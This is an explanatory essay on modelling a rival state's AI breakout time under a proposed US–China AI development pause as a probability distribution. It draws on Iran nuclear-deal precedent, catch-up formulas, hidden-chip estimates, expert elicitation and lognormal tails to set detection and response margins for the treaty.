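# Estimating a rival's AI breakout time as a probability distribution and setting treaty margins from it

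## What breakout time measures and what must be fixed before estimating it

Breakout time is how long a state that breaks an agreement would need to reach the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. Researchers now also use it for proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), in which rival states, above all the United States and China, would halt or limit the development of more powerful systems. Since no such agreement can make cheating impossible, the aim is to make it slow enough that the other side notices and responds in time.

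It takes three durations to say what "in time" means. *Breakout time* runs from the start of a violation to the forbidden capability. *Detection time* runs from the start of the violation to a finding that the other party will act on. *Response time* runs from that finding to the moment the countermeasure takes effect, whether the countermeasure is sanctions, sabotage or a restart of the other party's own AI programme. The agreement protects its parties only if

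$$\text{detection time} + \text{response time} < \text{breakout time}.$$

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model of a pause in frontier AI around nearly the same inequality, but also accounts for when the pause expires. If the pause expires before the honest party catches a violation, that party restarts on schedule anyway, so its exposure ends then.

The *detection window* is breakout time minus response time, the period within which a finding is still useful (Gan calls it the response window). The *margin* is breakout time minus both detection time and response time. If breakout takes 12 months and a response takes 2, the detection window is 10 months. If detection takes 7 months, the margin is 3 months.

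Detection time ends only with "a finding that the other party will act on," so it is longer than it may sound. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines detection time in nuclear safeguards as the longest period that may pass between the diversion of material and its detection by inspectors. A planner also needs to count the time it takes to convince a government, since a satellite image may convince an intelligence agency before it convinces the government. Gan points to a 1989 American assessment of the START treaty on strategic arms, which separated collecting information from judging how much the cheating mattered, and both of these from having countermeasures ready. As defined here, detection time includes both the collecting and the judging.

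Nobody knows these durations exactly, so the inequality holds only with some probability. The *miss probability* is the chance, given a violation, that the inequality fails, meaning the response takes effect only after breakout.

### The nuclear origin

Breakout time became a prominent measure during the negotiations that produced the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, released that April, defined it as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. American officials estimated that time at 2 to 3 months. Under the deal it would rise to at least one year, for at least ten years.

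The negotiators reached their target by limiting things that inspectors can count. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and only 5,060 of those would enrich. It would shrink its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 and enrich no further than 3.67 percent. Given those figures and the output of each machine, calculating the time needed to produce a bomb's worth of material takes little more than arithmetic. The output per machine was also reasonably well known. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), more than a decade of inspection reports had established it for Iran's first-generation centrifuge, and the United States reportedly had a set of the same machines to test its assumptions on.

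Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official in the Obama administration, later wrote that the purpose of the one-year breakout time was to allow enough time "to generate an international response", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The negotiators therefore started with how long they thought a response would take and worked backwards to the limits on centrifuges and uranium. A State Department official also told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had been helpful in "selling it politically", so a single round number in a treaty debate may be there partly because it helps sell the treaty.

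### What changes with AI

Calculations of Iran's nuclear breakout time had an agreed endpoint. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as 25 kilograms. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* stresses that this figure is approximate and is not the minimum needed for a bomb, but everybody uses it.

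Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count centrifuges, but nobody can say how many chips, running for how long, would produce a dangerous AI system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and therefore propose low limits on the scale of training.

The amount of computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability also shrinks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it by a factor of three each year. This progress can come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving on its own, or around two years' worth of progress. The amount of material needed for a nuclear weapon varies too. Estimates that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center reproduces put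 the highly enriched uranium in a 20-kiloton weapon at 16 kilograms for a country of low technical capability and 5 kilograms for one of high capability. But that factor of about three is the difference between the least and the most skilled bomb-makers, while AI developers have been gaining a similar factor every year.

A state that lags in AI advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the economists' term for taking up the leader's ideas by any channel. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind draws 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan inferred that share by fitting the model to assumed targets and did not measure it, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But if it is even roughly right, a rival's breakout time depends heavily on how well the other side keeps its secrets, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the rival's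 own facilities.

### Reading a distribution

The Arms Control Association reported that estimates of Iran's breakout time in mid-2020 ranged from three to six months, even with inspectors on site, mostly because outsiders knew less about the performance of the newer centrifuges. The range for AI will be much wider, and a planner needs a probability distribution to know how likely different values within it are.

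We can picture the distribution as a hundred breakout attempts of the same kind in which the unknowns turn out differently. In some, the rival has more hidden chips than anyone believed, and in others a key training run fails and has to start again. If we order the attempts from fastest to slowest, the duration of the tenth is the *10th percentile*, meaning that one attempt in ten is at least that fast. The fiftieth gives the 50th percentile, or median, and the ninetieth gives the 90th percentile. The *80% interval* runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and an analyst who states one is claiming an eight-in-ten chance that the true breakout time lies inside it. The low percentiles are the pessimistic ones because a faster breakout is more dangerous.

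Such distributions tend to have a long tail on the slow side, because a project's duration can't fall below zero but has almost no upper limit. Gan quotes published forecasts of how long a late stage of AI development will take, from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Their medians run from 9 to 18 months, while their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The average of a distribution like this is well above its median. A planner who designed for the average would be letting slow attempts offset fast ones, even though a treaty gains nothing from catching a slow cheater with years to spare.

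The planner can calculate the miss probability from the same hundred attempts. If detection and response together always take eight months, and 20 of the attempts finish within that time, the miss probability is 20 percent. In practice, detection and response times also vary, so the planner has to compare whole distributions.

This assumes that all hundred attempts are at the same thing. Much of the apparent disagreement about breakout times comes from people timing different things, so an analyst has to specify the starting point, the end point and the route the rival takes, and state that the estimate assumes the rival attempts a breakout.

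### Where the clock starts

Breakout time begins with a violation, and the text of the agreement determines what a violation is. The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, is the most fully worked-out text among the proposals discussed here. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its main limits concern the amount of computation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetical steps of a computer:

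| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Restricted or banned |

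An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a cheat who stayed under the cluster limit would need two years at full theoretical speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about four at realistic efficiency. Ten thousand hidden H100s, also at full theoretical speed, would reach it in little more than a day.

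Reaching 10^24 FLOP is a violation, but it is far short of breakout. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The gap between the first forbidden act and the feared capability is deliberate, and it affects the estimate. A state might secretly collect chips for a year and then train for four months. If only the training breaks the agreement, its breakout time is four months. If the hidden cluster is itself a violation, as under the MIRI draft, the same conduct gives a breakout time of 16 months, and inspectors have a year of chip purchases to look for.

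Inspectors also don't have to prove intent, because under Article II of the draft the parties assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. That should shorten detection time, though perhaps by less than it seems. MIRI's *Summary* of the text describes a five-day deadline for answering an inquiry, after which an Executive Council may rule on the dispute. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so a formal ruling against either would probably need the vote of the accused. In practice, each would rely on its own intelligence services, which it is expected to use under the draft, and on an article that permits protective action, from sanctions to targeted military strikes, on credible evidence.

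Breakout time depends on what a rival already has when it starts to cheat. A rival with chips in a working data centre can begin at once, while one that has to build the data centre first needs longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, gives about 4 months for the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far and 12 months for the fastest planned one of gigawatt scale. Scher and colleagues concede that their own draft, which leaves existing chips in place under monitoring, may leave breakout time too short. They think that if states decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild.

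The starting position also includes knowledge, which is harder to take away. After the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, Iran gained experience with more advanced centrifuges. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials later said that even if Iran returned to all the old limits, its breakout time would be shorter than the original one year. An AI developer that has trained a frontier model would keep a similar advantage after handing over its chips.

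An analyst often won't know the rival's starting position. For example, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025 and has not been able to inspect the sites that Israel and the United States bombed that month. In such cases, the analyst states what the estimate assumes about the starting position and widens the distribution to reflect the uncertainty.

### Where the clock stops

The choice of endpoint can change a breakout estimate by more than all the technical uncertainty combined. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* that before the strikes of June 2025, American intelligence agencies had estimated Iran would need about nine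 months to build an actual weapon, and that they raised the estimate to about a year afterwards. People who quote one week and people who quote nine months may agree on every fact about Iran and differ only in the endpoint they use.

In one AI case in Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to halt capability research for 36 months. The follower cheats from the first day, and the leader doesn't notice and stays paused. After 12 months, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen capability. Gan took the 12-month figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the follower's speed to it. If breakout means overtaking the leader, breakout time is 12 months, and the leader has to both detect the cheating and respond within that time.

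But if the leader waits out the full 36 months and then restarts, it still reaches the model's final milestone, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, at month 39.6, before the follower does. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace, while the leader's stock of chips keeps growing through the pause. The leader's research capacity doubles every twelve months, so it restarts with eight times what it had and completes in 3.6 months research that would have taken 18 months at the outset. If breakout means reaching the final milestone first, this follower never breaks out, and the agreement would survive its cheating even without inspectors.

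Which of these events counts as breakout depends on how much a temporary lead is worth. From month 12 to at least month 36, the cheating country would have the more capable AI. If it could use those two years to gain a lasting advantage, say by using its systems against the other side, then overtaking is the event to prevent. If a lead is worth little until someone reaches the top, the planner can be much more relaxed. Gan assumes for his main results that the lead is valuable in itself, and acknowledges that the physical part of the model doesn't establish this. The assumption is a judgement about strategy and war that more data on chips won't settle.

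The overtaking definition doesn't work when the two countries are equal. If both pause at the same level, the first day of secret work puts the cheat ahead, so breakout time is zero and no amount of monitoring could be enough. Gan therefore switches to a decisive lead, measured in months of full-speed progress. Breakout time at the start of the pause then equals whatever lead is assumed to be decisive, whether 6 months or 18. This result only repeats the definition, which is uncomfortable, but it makes the assumption easy for critics to find.

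The finish line in the MIRI draft is a system able to destroy humanity, and no one could safely test whether a system had that ability. A planner using that draft would have to pick an earlier, observable milestone, such as an AI that automates AI research, and explain why the agreement has failed once a rival reaches it.

### Open and secret routes

A rival can break out openly, by renouncing the agreement and using everything it has, or it can attempt a "sneak-out", the nuclear analysts' term for breaking out with secret facilities. The American government's well-known one-year estimate for Iran was for the open route and assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. But the Congressional Research Service and the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* both point out that the government long thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones.

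The routes differ in every term of the inequality. An open breakout is fast because the rival can use all its chips and its best people, but it is detected almost immediately, which leaves nearly all of the breakout time for the response. In a secret attempt, the rival can use only what it can hide, which should slow it down, but detection may take many months. Each route therefore needs its own distribution, set against its own detection time. Pairing the speed of an open breakout with the detection time of a secret one describes a rival that doesn't exist and makes almost any agreement look hopeless. Gan's follower comes close to this because it runs its entire normal research programme in secret, which a state under inspection could hardly manage. His 12 months is therefore probably an underestimate for a secret attempt by that follower. A rival may also combine the two routes, working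 in secret until it is discovered or nearly finished and then using all its resources.

### Whether the rival tries

A breakout estimate is how long the rival would take to break out if it tried. The chance that it tries within a stated period, the *attempt probability*, is a separate number estimated from different evidence. Breakout time depends on chips, algorithms and engineers, whereas the attempt probability depends on what the rival's leaders want, what they fear, and whether they expect to get away with it.

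A short breakout time is by itself poor evidence that a state intends to break out. In the same year that the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran was less than a week from having the material for a bomb, the public American intelligence assessment stated that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". Five years earlier, the Arms Control Association had observed that Iran's breakout time had fallen considerably over the previous year, with no sign that its leaders had moved towards building a bomb.

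The attempt probability and the miss probability are multiplied only at the end. If the rival has a 5 percent chance of attempting a breakout over the life of an agreement, and the response has a 20 percent chance of failing to stop an attempt, the chance of an unstopped breakout is 1 percent. An analyst who lengthens the breakout time estimate because the rival seems peaceful counts the peacefulness twice, once in each probability, and anyone who later changes their mind about the rival's intentions will be unable to remove that adjustment.

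However, the chance that a rival attempts a breakout and the time it would need are not fully independent. The rival knows more than any outsider about its own hidden chips and unpublished algorithms, and it is more likely to try when these make success look quick. Actual attempts will therefore be faster, on average, than attempts starting on a random date, so an estimate conditional on an attempt should lean towards shorter times. It is hard to say how far it should lean, because there are no past AI breakouts to learn from.

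## Building the distribution from its parts

Without past breakouts to read a distribution from, an analyst could ask experts for the whole breakout time at once, but each answer would bundle several guesses together, and two experts who both said "a year" might have got there for opposite reasons. It works better to split breakout time into quantities that somebody has evidence about and then rebuild the total. Four inputs do most of the work:

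- the computing power available to the violator;
- the speed of its own research with that computing power;
- the ideas it gains from the leader, whether through publication, hiring or theft;
- the capability it still has to gain, from its starting position to the chosen endpoint.

The analyst gives each input a range, usually a median and an 80% interval, and notes which inputs tend to be high or low together. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the resulting breakout time, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The output is a larger version of the hundred imagined attempts, and the thousandth-fastest of 10,000 results is the 10th percentile.

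The simulation also needs a rule for turning the inputs into a time, and Gan's model of a leader and a follower supplies one.

### Gan's catch-up formula

Gan starts with a leader that halts and a follower that carries on. Call the capability gap between them $G$, and its size at the moment of the halt $G_0$. Each month the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, $a$, while diffusion closes a fixed share, $\delta$, of whatever gap is left. The gap therefore shrinks at the speed $a + \delta G$, and it reaches zero after

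$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}.$$

Here $u$ is the ratio of a follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the halt. A follower with $u = 4$ gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas and one-fifth from its own.

Analysts rarely know $G_0$, but they often have a view on how many months the follower is behind. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag in months is the gap divided by its speed, or $L = G_0/(a + \delta G_0)$. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an expression in $u$ alone:

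$$\frac{T}{L} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

A six-month lag gives a 12-month catch-up when this ratio equals 2, which happens at $u \approx 3.9$. Diffusion then supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at the halt and closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. Working through the formula with these values gives the following path, with the gap measured in months of progress at the pace before the halt:

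| Months after the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed, relative to its speed at the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower takes twelve months to catch up, instead of the six it would have taken at its original speed, because it gradually runs out of things to copy and by the end has only its own slow research. It closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

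The formula takes the 12-month catch-up as a target and gives the share of the follower's progress that diffusion must supply to meet it. The result is therefore not evidence that a real follower would need a year. The AI Futures Project paired its 12-month catch-up with a proposed lag of four to eight months. Gan calculated that diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, and 58 percent if it were eight.

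A planner will usually want to reverse this calculation and find the catch-up time from the lag and the diffusion share. With a six-month lag, a diffusion share of 58 percent gives a catch-up time of 9 months, and a share of 94 percent gives 18. With no diffusion and research at a constant speed, the catch-up time equals the six-month lag. Catch-up takes longer at higher diffusion shares because the comparison is between followers that were all keeping pace before the halt, and those that relied more on copying the leader's ideas are less able to advance on their own.

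The formula treats the follower's own research speed as constant. In Gan's full model it rises, because the follower's computing power keeps growing and better AI speeds up AI research. For that model, he reports a diffusion rate of 10.6 percent a month and an initial diffusion share of 81 percent. Putting those numbers into the simple formula gives almost 16 months instead of 12, so an analyst has to take the parameters and the equation from the same version of the model.

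Gan says his numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of what any country can do. A planner can still use the equations by replacing Gan's single values with ranges.

### Why equal computing power cuts the time to 4.4 months

The follower in Gan's main example does very little research of its own. Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so that four times as many chips double the speed. On that assumption, the follower's own research is what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce. He then varies the example, keeping the six-month lag but giving the follower more research capacity and less diffusion. In the table below, the middle column comes from squaring Gan's figures for relative research speed:

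| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Computing power equivalent to own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 50% | 6.0 months |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 months |

Without diffusion, the catch-up time at the start of a pause follows a different formula:

$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\gamma L}}{\kappa}\right].$$

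Here $\kappa$ is the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's, and $\gamma$ is the growth rate of research capacity. Gan sets $\gamma$ so that capacity doubles every 12 months. If the follower has equal computing power, $\kappa = 1$, and a six-month lag gives 4.4 months.

The catch-up time is less than six months because the leader made its last six months of progress with fewer chips than it has now. Six months ago, its research capacity was 71 percent of today's. A follower with today's capacity can do the same work faster, and its capacity keeps growing as it works. For the same reason, catching up takes less time if the violation starts later in a pause.

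By the same formula, Gan's main follower would need about 20 months instead of 12 if the diffusion of leaked ideas stopped at the halt and the follower had only its own research.

Gan tested how much the 12-month figure shifts when one input changes. Halving the diffusion rate raises it to 14.9 months, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. These shifts are all modest, and a planner would gain more from establishing which kind of follower the rival is, since that accounts for the entire difference between 12 months and 4.4.

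### How much computing power a violator could have

A secret attempt depends on how much computing power the rival can hide. The most direct estimate comes from *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supporting material, as readers have quoted it, covers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. The 80% interval for what such an effort could acquire is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to about 200,000 to 2.8 million of them.

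That interval applies only to the secret route under a well-run agreement, because it assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that the diversion leaves no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group also says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a related figure from the same group: the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the interval, though it counts all untraced chips, not just those a Chinese programme could get.

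Counts of today's chips give some idea of the starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use data from Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI searched only for large sites and identified the facilities that house 15 percent of these chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, or 22 percent of the total, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Most of these 4.5 million probably sit in ordinary data centres whose owners nobody has yet had reason to list, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, though no inspector has yet asked for declarations.

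Chips have already evaded one control regime. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power. The low end has the firmest support, since indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000.

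If we count each of the 20.2 million chips as one H100-equivalent, which is only roughly right, the median smuggling estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock. That is more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because the smuggling took place over years under export controls much weaker than an inspected agreement, and because a smuggled chip may still be in a data centre that a Chinese declaration would include. But an analyst who doubts that governments would enforce an agreement competently has good reason to raise the upper end of the interval.

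At full theoretical speed, 200,000 H100s would pass the MIRI draft's training ceiling in under an hour and a half, so the breakout time of a secret programme this large would depend almost entirely on how long the research takes.

Gan's formula without diffusion gives a rough idea of that. Suppose the leader holds half of the world's AI computing power and both sides put the same share of theirs into research. A secret programme with 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world total would then have 0.2 to 2.8 percent as much as the leader, and would need between 17 and 35 months to make up a six-month lag. But the formula assumes that the violator's computing power doubles every six months, and a hidden programme would struggle to add chips at that rate under inspection. If its stock stays fixed, the same calculation gives 30 months for the largest programme and more than nine years for the smallest.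 Whether the programme can grow matters as much as its starting size, and the published intervals cover only the starting size.

### How fast algorithms improve

How much capability a violator still has to gain depends on how breakout is defined. If breakout means overtaking a leader whose progress is frozen, the violator has to make up its lag behind that leader, and the AI Futures Project's figure of four to eight months can serve as a first range for that lag. If breakout means reaching a fixed milestone, such as an AI that automates AI research, the analyst has to estimate how much computation the milestone takes and how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount.

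Estimates of that second quantity differ widely. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly saving, which is at the low end. Estimates from December 2025, by Ho and colleagues and by researchers at MIRI, extend the range to about 60-fold. If a rival's hidden chips could supply only a tenth of the computation it needs, better algorithms would make up the shortfall in about 25 months at a threefold yearly saving, or in less than seven months at 60-fold.

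Some of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. The cost of matching an AI capability falls rapidly once somebody has built it, because others know it's possible and can learn from the finished system. The cost of reaching a capability that nobody has reached may fall much more slowly. A violator that is behind the leader benefits from the faster rate, but one that has caught up gets only the slower rate.

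A fast rate based on matching existing systems already includes much of what Gan calls diffusion. An analyst who uses that rate and then adds a separate allowance for the leader's leaked ideas counts that copying twice and will underestimate the breakout time.

All such rates also come from an industry running at full speed. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, attributes recent AI progress to four trends that reinforce each other: better hardware, more efficient use of algorithms and data, rising investment, and new training methods. A halt would weaken most of them. A secret programme would have fewer people and fewer chips for experiments, and the legal industry would produce fewer ideas for it to take. The yearly saving during an agreement should therefore be lower than the historical one, but nobody has been able to observe by how much. The AI Futures Project's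 plan lets computing power grow while heavily limiting algorithmic progress, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

### Linking inputs that move together

Suppose the analyst settles on a lag of 4 to 8 months and a diffusion share of 58 to 94 percent. In Gan's simple formula, the short lag with the low share gives a catch-up time of 6 months, and the long lag with the high share gives 24 months. The simulation will produce these extreme combinations more or less often depending on whether the two inputs are correlated.

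The lag and the diffusion share are probably correlated. A rival with plenty of its own chips will tend to be both closer behind the leader and less dependent on copying, so a short lag tends to go with a low diffusion share, and both make catch-up faster. A simulation that draws the two independently will often pair a short lag with a high share, so it will produce too many middling results and too few very fast or very slow ones. Gan's cases can't show how the two are related, because he held the catch-up time at 12 months, which forced the shortest lag to go with the highest share.

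The cleanest way to handle such links is to simulate their common cause. For example, an analyst might suspect that a capable intelligence service would help a rival both acquire chips secretly and steal ideas. The simulation can then draw the quality of the intelligence service first and use it to shift the ranges for both inputs. People can debate this assumption more easily than a correlation coefficient because they already have views on how good intelligence services are.

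Links can also narrow the distribution when their effects offset each other. For example, a secret programme that recruits widely gets more research done, but it may then have to shut down sooner or move more slowly to avoid notice. Leaving out the links assumes that every correlation is zero, which will usually make the range of breakout times too narrow.

### Asking experts

Data alone won't produce a range for several of these inputs, so the analyst has to ask experts. Doing this in a structured way is called expert elicitation. The details vary, but a typical exercise runs as follows.

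The analyst begins by defining each quantity precisely enough that all the experts answer the same question. "How many chips could the rival hide?" is too vague. "How many H100-equivalents would be running outside declared facilities one year after signature, if the rival decided to cheat on the first day?" is specific enough that an expert's answer could in principle be wrong. Different inputs also require different experts, since someone who knows the chip supply chain may have nothing useful to say about the rate of algorithmic progress.

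Each expert then answers alone. Asking for the low and high values before the median helps, because people who first name a central figure tend to stay too close to it. The analyst can check an answer with an imaginary bet. An expert who gives a 10th percentile of 100,000 chips should be indifferent between winning a prize if the true number is below 100,000 and winning it by drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. If the expert clearly prefers to bet on the chips, their 10th percentile is too high.

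Next, the experts read each other's answers and reasons, usually without names, and privately revise their own. This procedure goes back to the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the early Cold War. Exchanging reasons is more useful than the agreement it tends to produce. If one expert knows about a factory that the others had forgotten, the others should revise their estimates. But if experts revise only because they are outnumbered, the group's range narrows even though no one has learned anything.

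Elicitation can't create knowledge that the experts don't have, and in this field they have mostly read the same few documents. The AI Futures Project's 12-month catch-up estimate and Gan's are a single judgement, though a reader could mistake them for two independent estimates that agree. An analyst should therefore ask each expert where a number comes from and count answers with the same origin as one piece of evidence.

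### When to mix and when to average

Experts and models will still disagree at the end, and the analyst has to combine their estimates. Averaging is reasonable if they broadly agree on how a breakout would work and differ because each has estimated the same thing imperfectly. For example, if three estimates of the number of chips in a country are based on customs data, electricity use and company accounts, averaging them will partly cancel out their errors.

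Averaging goes wrong when models disagree about how the world works. Suppose there are two models of the same rival. In the fast model, the rival has large computing resources of its own, and the median breakout time is 6 months. In the slow model, the rival depends on the leader's ideas, and the median is 24 months. Each has a fairly narrow 80% interval, from about 0.6 to 1.7 times its median. If an analyst considers the models equally likely and averages them percentile by percentile, the resulting distribution is centred on 15 months, which is unlikely under either model.

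To mix the models instead, the simulation tosses a coin at the start of every run to decide which one is true, and then draws the inputs from that model. Half of the results cluster around 6 months and half around 24. The difference matters most for the fast attempts:

| | Averaging the percentiles | Mixing the models |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 9.0 months | 4.3 months |
| Chance of breakout within 8 months | 6% | 38% |

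If detection and response together take eight months, the two methods give very different assessments of the same agreement, even though they use the same models and weights. Mixing gives the right answer here because the rival will be in one situation or the other, not somewhere in between.

The weights are judgements and will attract criticism, so it's sensible to report each model's result separately and let readers try other weights. The combined result is often less sensitive to the weights than readers expect. If the fast model gets a weight of only 20 percent, the chance of breakout within eight months is still about 16 percent, nearly all of it from that model. Planners can disagree about whether the fast model deserves a weight of 20 percent or 50 percent, but they need to be almost certain it's false before ignoring it.

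Breakout estimates involve several choices of this kind. For instance, research may or may not speed up sharply once AI systems do most of it, and a secret programme may or may not be able to keep drawing on the leader's ideas. Ranges within a single model don't represent these uncertainties, however wide they are.

### A running example

The example from here on is invented. Two states have agreed to halt AI development above a certain level. Analysts in one state estimate how long the other, taking the secret route, would need after its first violation to develop an AI that automates AI research. Their distribution is a lognormal with a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 0.7.

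A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation of 0.7 applies to the logarithm, which in practice makes it a multiplying factor: $e^{0.7}$ is about 2, so roughly two-thirds of attempts take between half the median and twice the median, or between 6 and 24 months. Any percentile follows from

$$T_p = 12 \times e^{0.7\,z_p},$$

where $z_p$ is the matching point on the standard bell curve, for example −1.28 for the 10th percentile.

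| | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3.8 |
| 10th percentile | 4.9 |
| 25th percentile | 7.5 |
| Median | 12 |
| 75th percentile | 19 |
| 90th percentile | 29 |
| 95th percentile | 38 |
| Mean | 15.3 |

The 80% interval therefore runs from 4.9 to 29 months.

A lognormal is a natural choice when a quantity is the product of several uncertain factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Breakout time is roughly a product, since it is the remaining research divided by the speed of research, which depends on the number of chips multiplied by their productivity. Estimates of such quantities often have this shape. In Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips, for instance, the median is 2.3 times the bottom and the top is 2.4 times the median, close to the equal ratios a lognormal would give.

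The invented log standard deviation of 0.7 could come from four independent inputs that multiply together, if analysts know each one's effect on breakout time to within a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, with 80 percent confidence. Each input then has a log standard deviation of 0.35. Variances of independent inputs add, so the combined log standard deviation is the square root of $4 \times 0.35^2$, or 0.7. Positive correlation between inputs widens the distribution. If two of the four have a correlation of 0.5, the 10th percentile falls from 4.9 months to 4.4. If every pair has that correlation, the 10th percentile falls to 2.9 months and the 90th rises from 29 months to about 50.

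If the four inputs are independent, setting them all to their pessimistic ends gives a figure well below the 10th percentile of the total, because they rarely all turn out badly together.

Real inputs may well be less certain than these. The top of the AI Futures Project's interval for hidden computing power is 14 times the bottom. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power and the hidden stock stays fixed, this input alone would contribute a log standard deviation of about 0.5, and its variance would be more than half of the total in the example. The disagreement about algorithms would add further uncertainty. An estimate for a real country would therefore probably be wider than the example's range of 4.9 to 29 months.

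The lognormal is least reliable in the short tail. Analysts mostly have evidence about typical cases, so they fit the curve to the middle of the distribution. The curve's shape then determines the 5th percentile, even if nobody has evidence about attempts that fast. The resulting estimate can be too short or too long.

The lognormal can be too pessimistic because some parts of a breakout add rather than multiply. The violator may have to install its chips, then do the research, then complete a long training run, and luck in the research won't shorten the installation. The lognormal ignores such minimum times. In the running example, it puts a 2.4 percent chance on a breakout within three months. If installation and training together can't take less than three months, the true chance is zero, and a better model would be a fixed three months plus a lognormal for the research. Gan's formula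 isn't a pure product either. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up, doubling the follower's own research speed cuts the catch-up time to about 8 months, not 6, because part of the progress comes from diffusion, which hasn't changed.

The more dangerous error is making the tail too thin. A lognormal built from ordinary variation in the usual inputs leaves out the possibility that the rival has a large head start, such as a stolen copy of the leader's best system or an unpublished advance on the scale of the transformer. Suppose the analysts in the example see a 5 percent chance of such a head start, and in that case expect a median breakout time of 2 months with the same log standard deviation. Including this possibility lowers the overall median only slightly, from 12 months to about 11.5, but it raises the chance of a breakout within three months from 2.4 percent to almost 6 percent.

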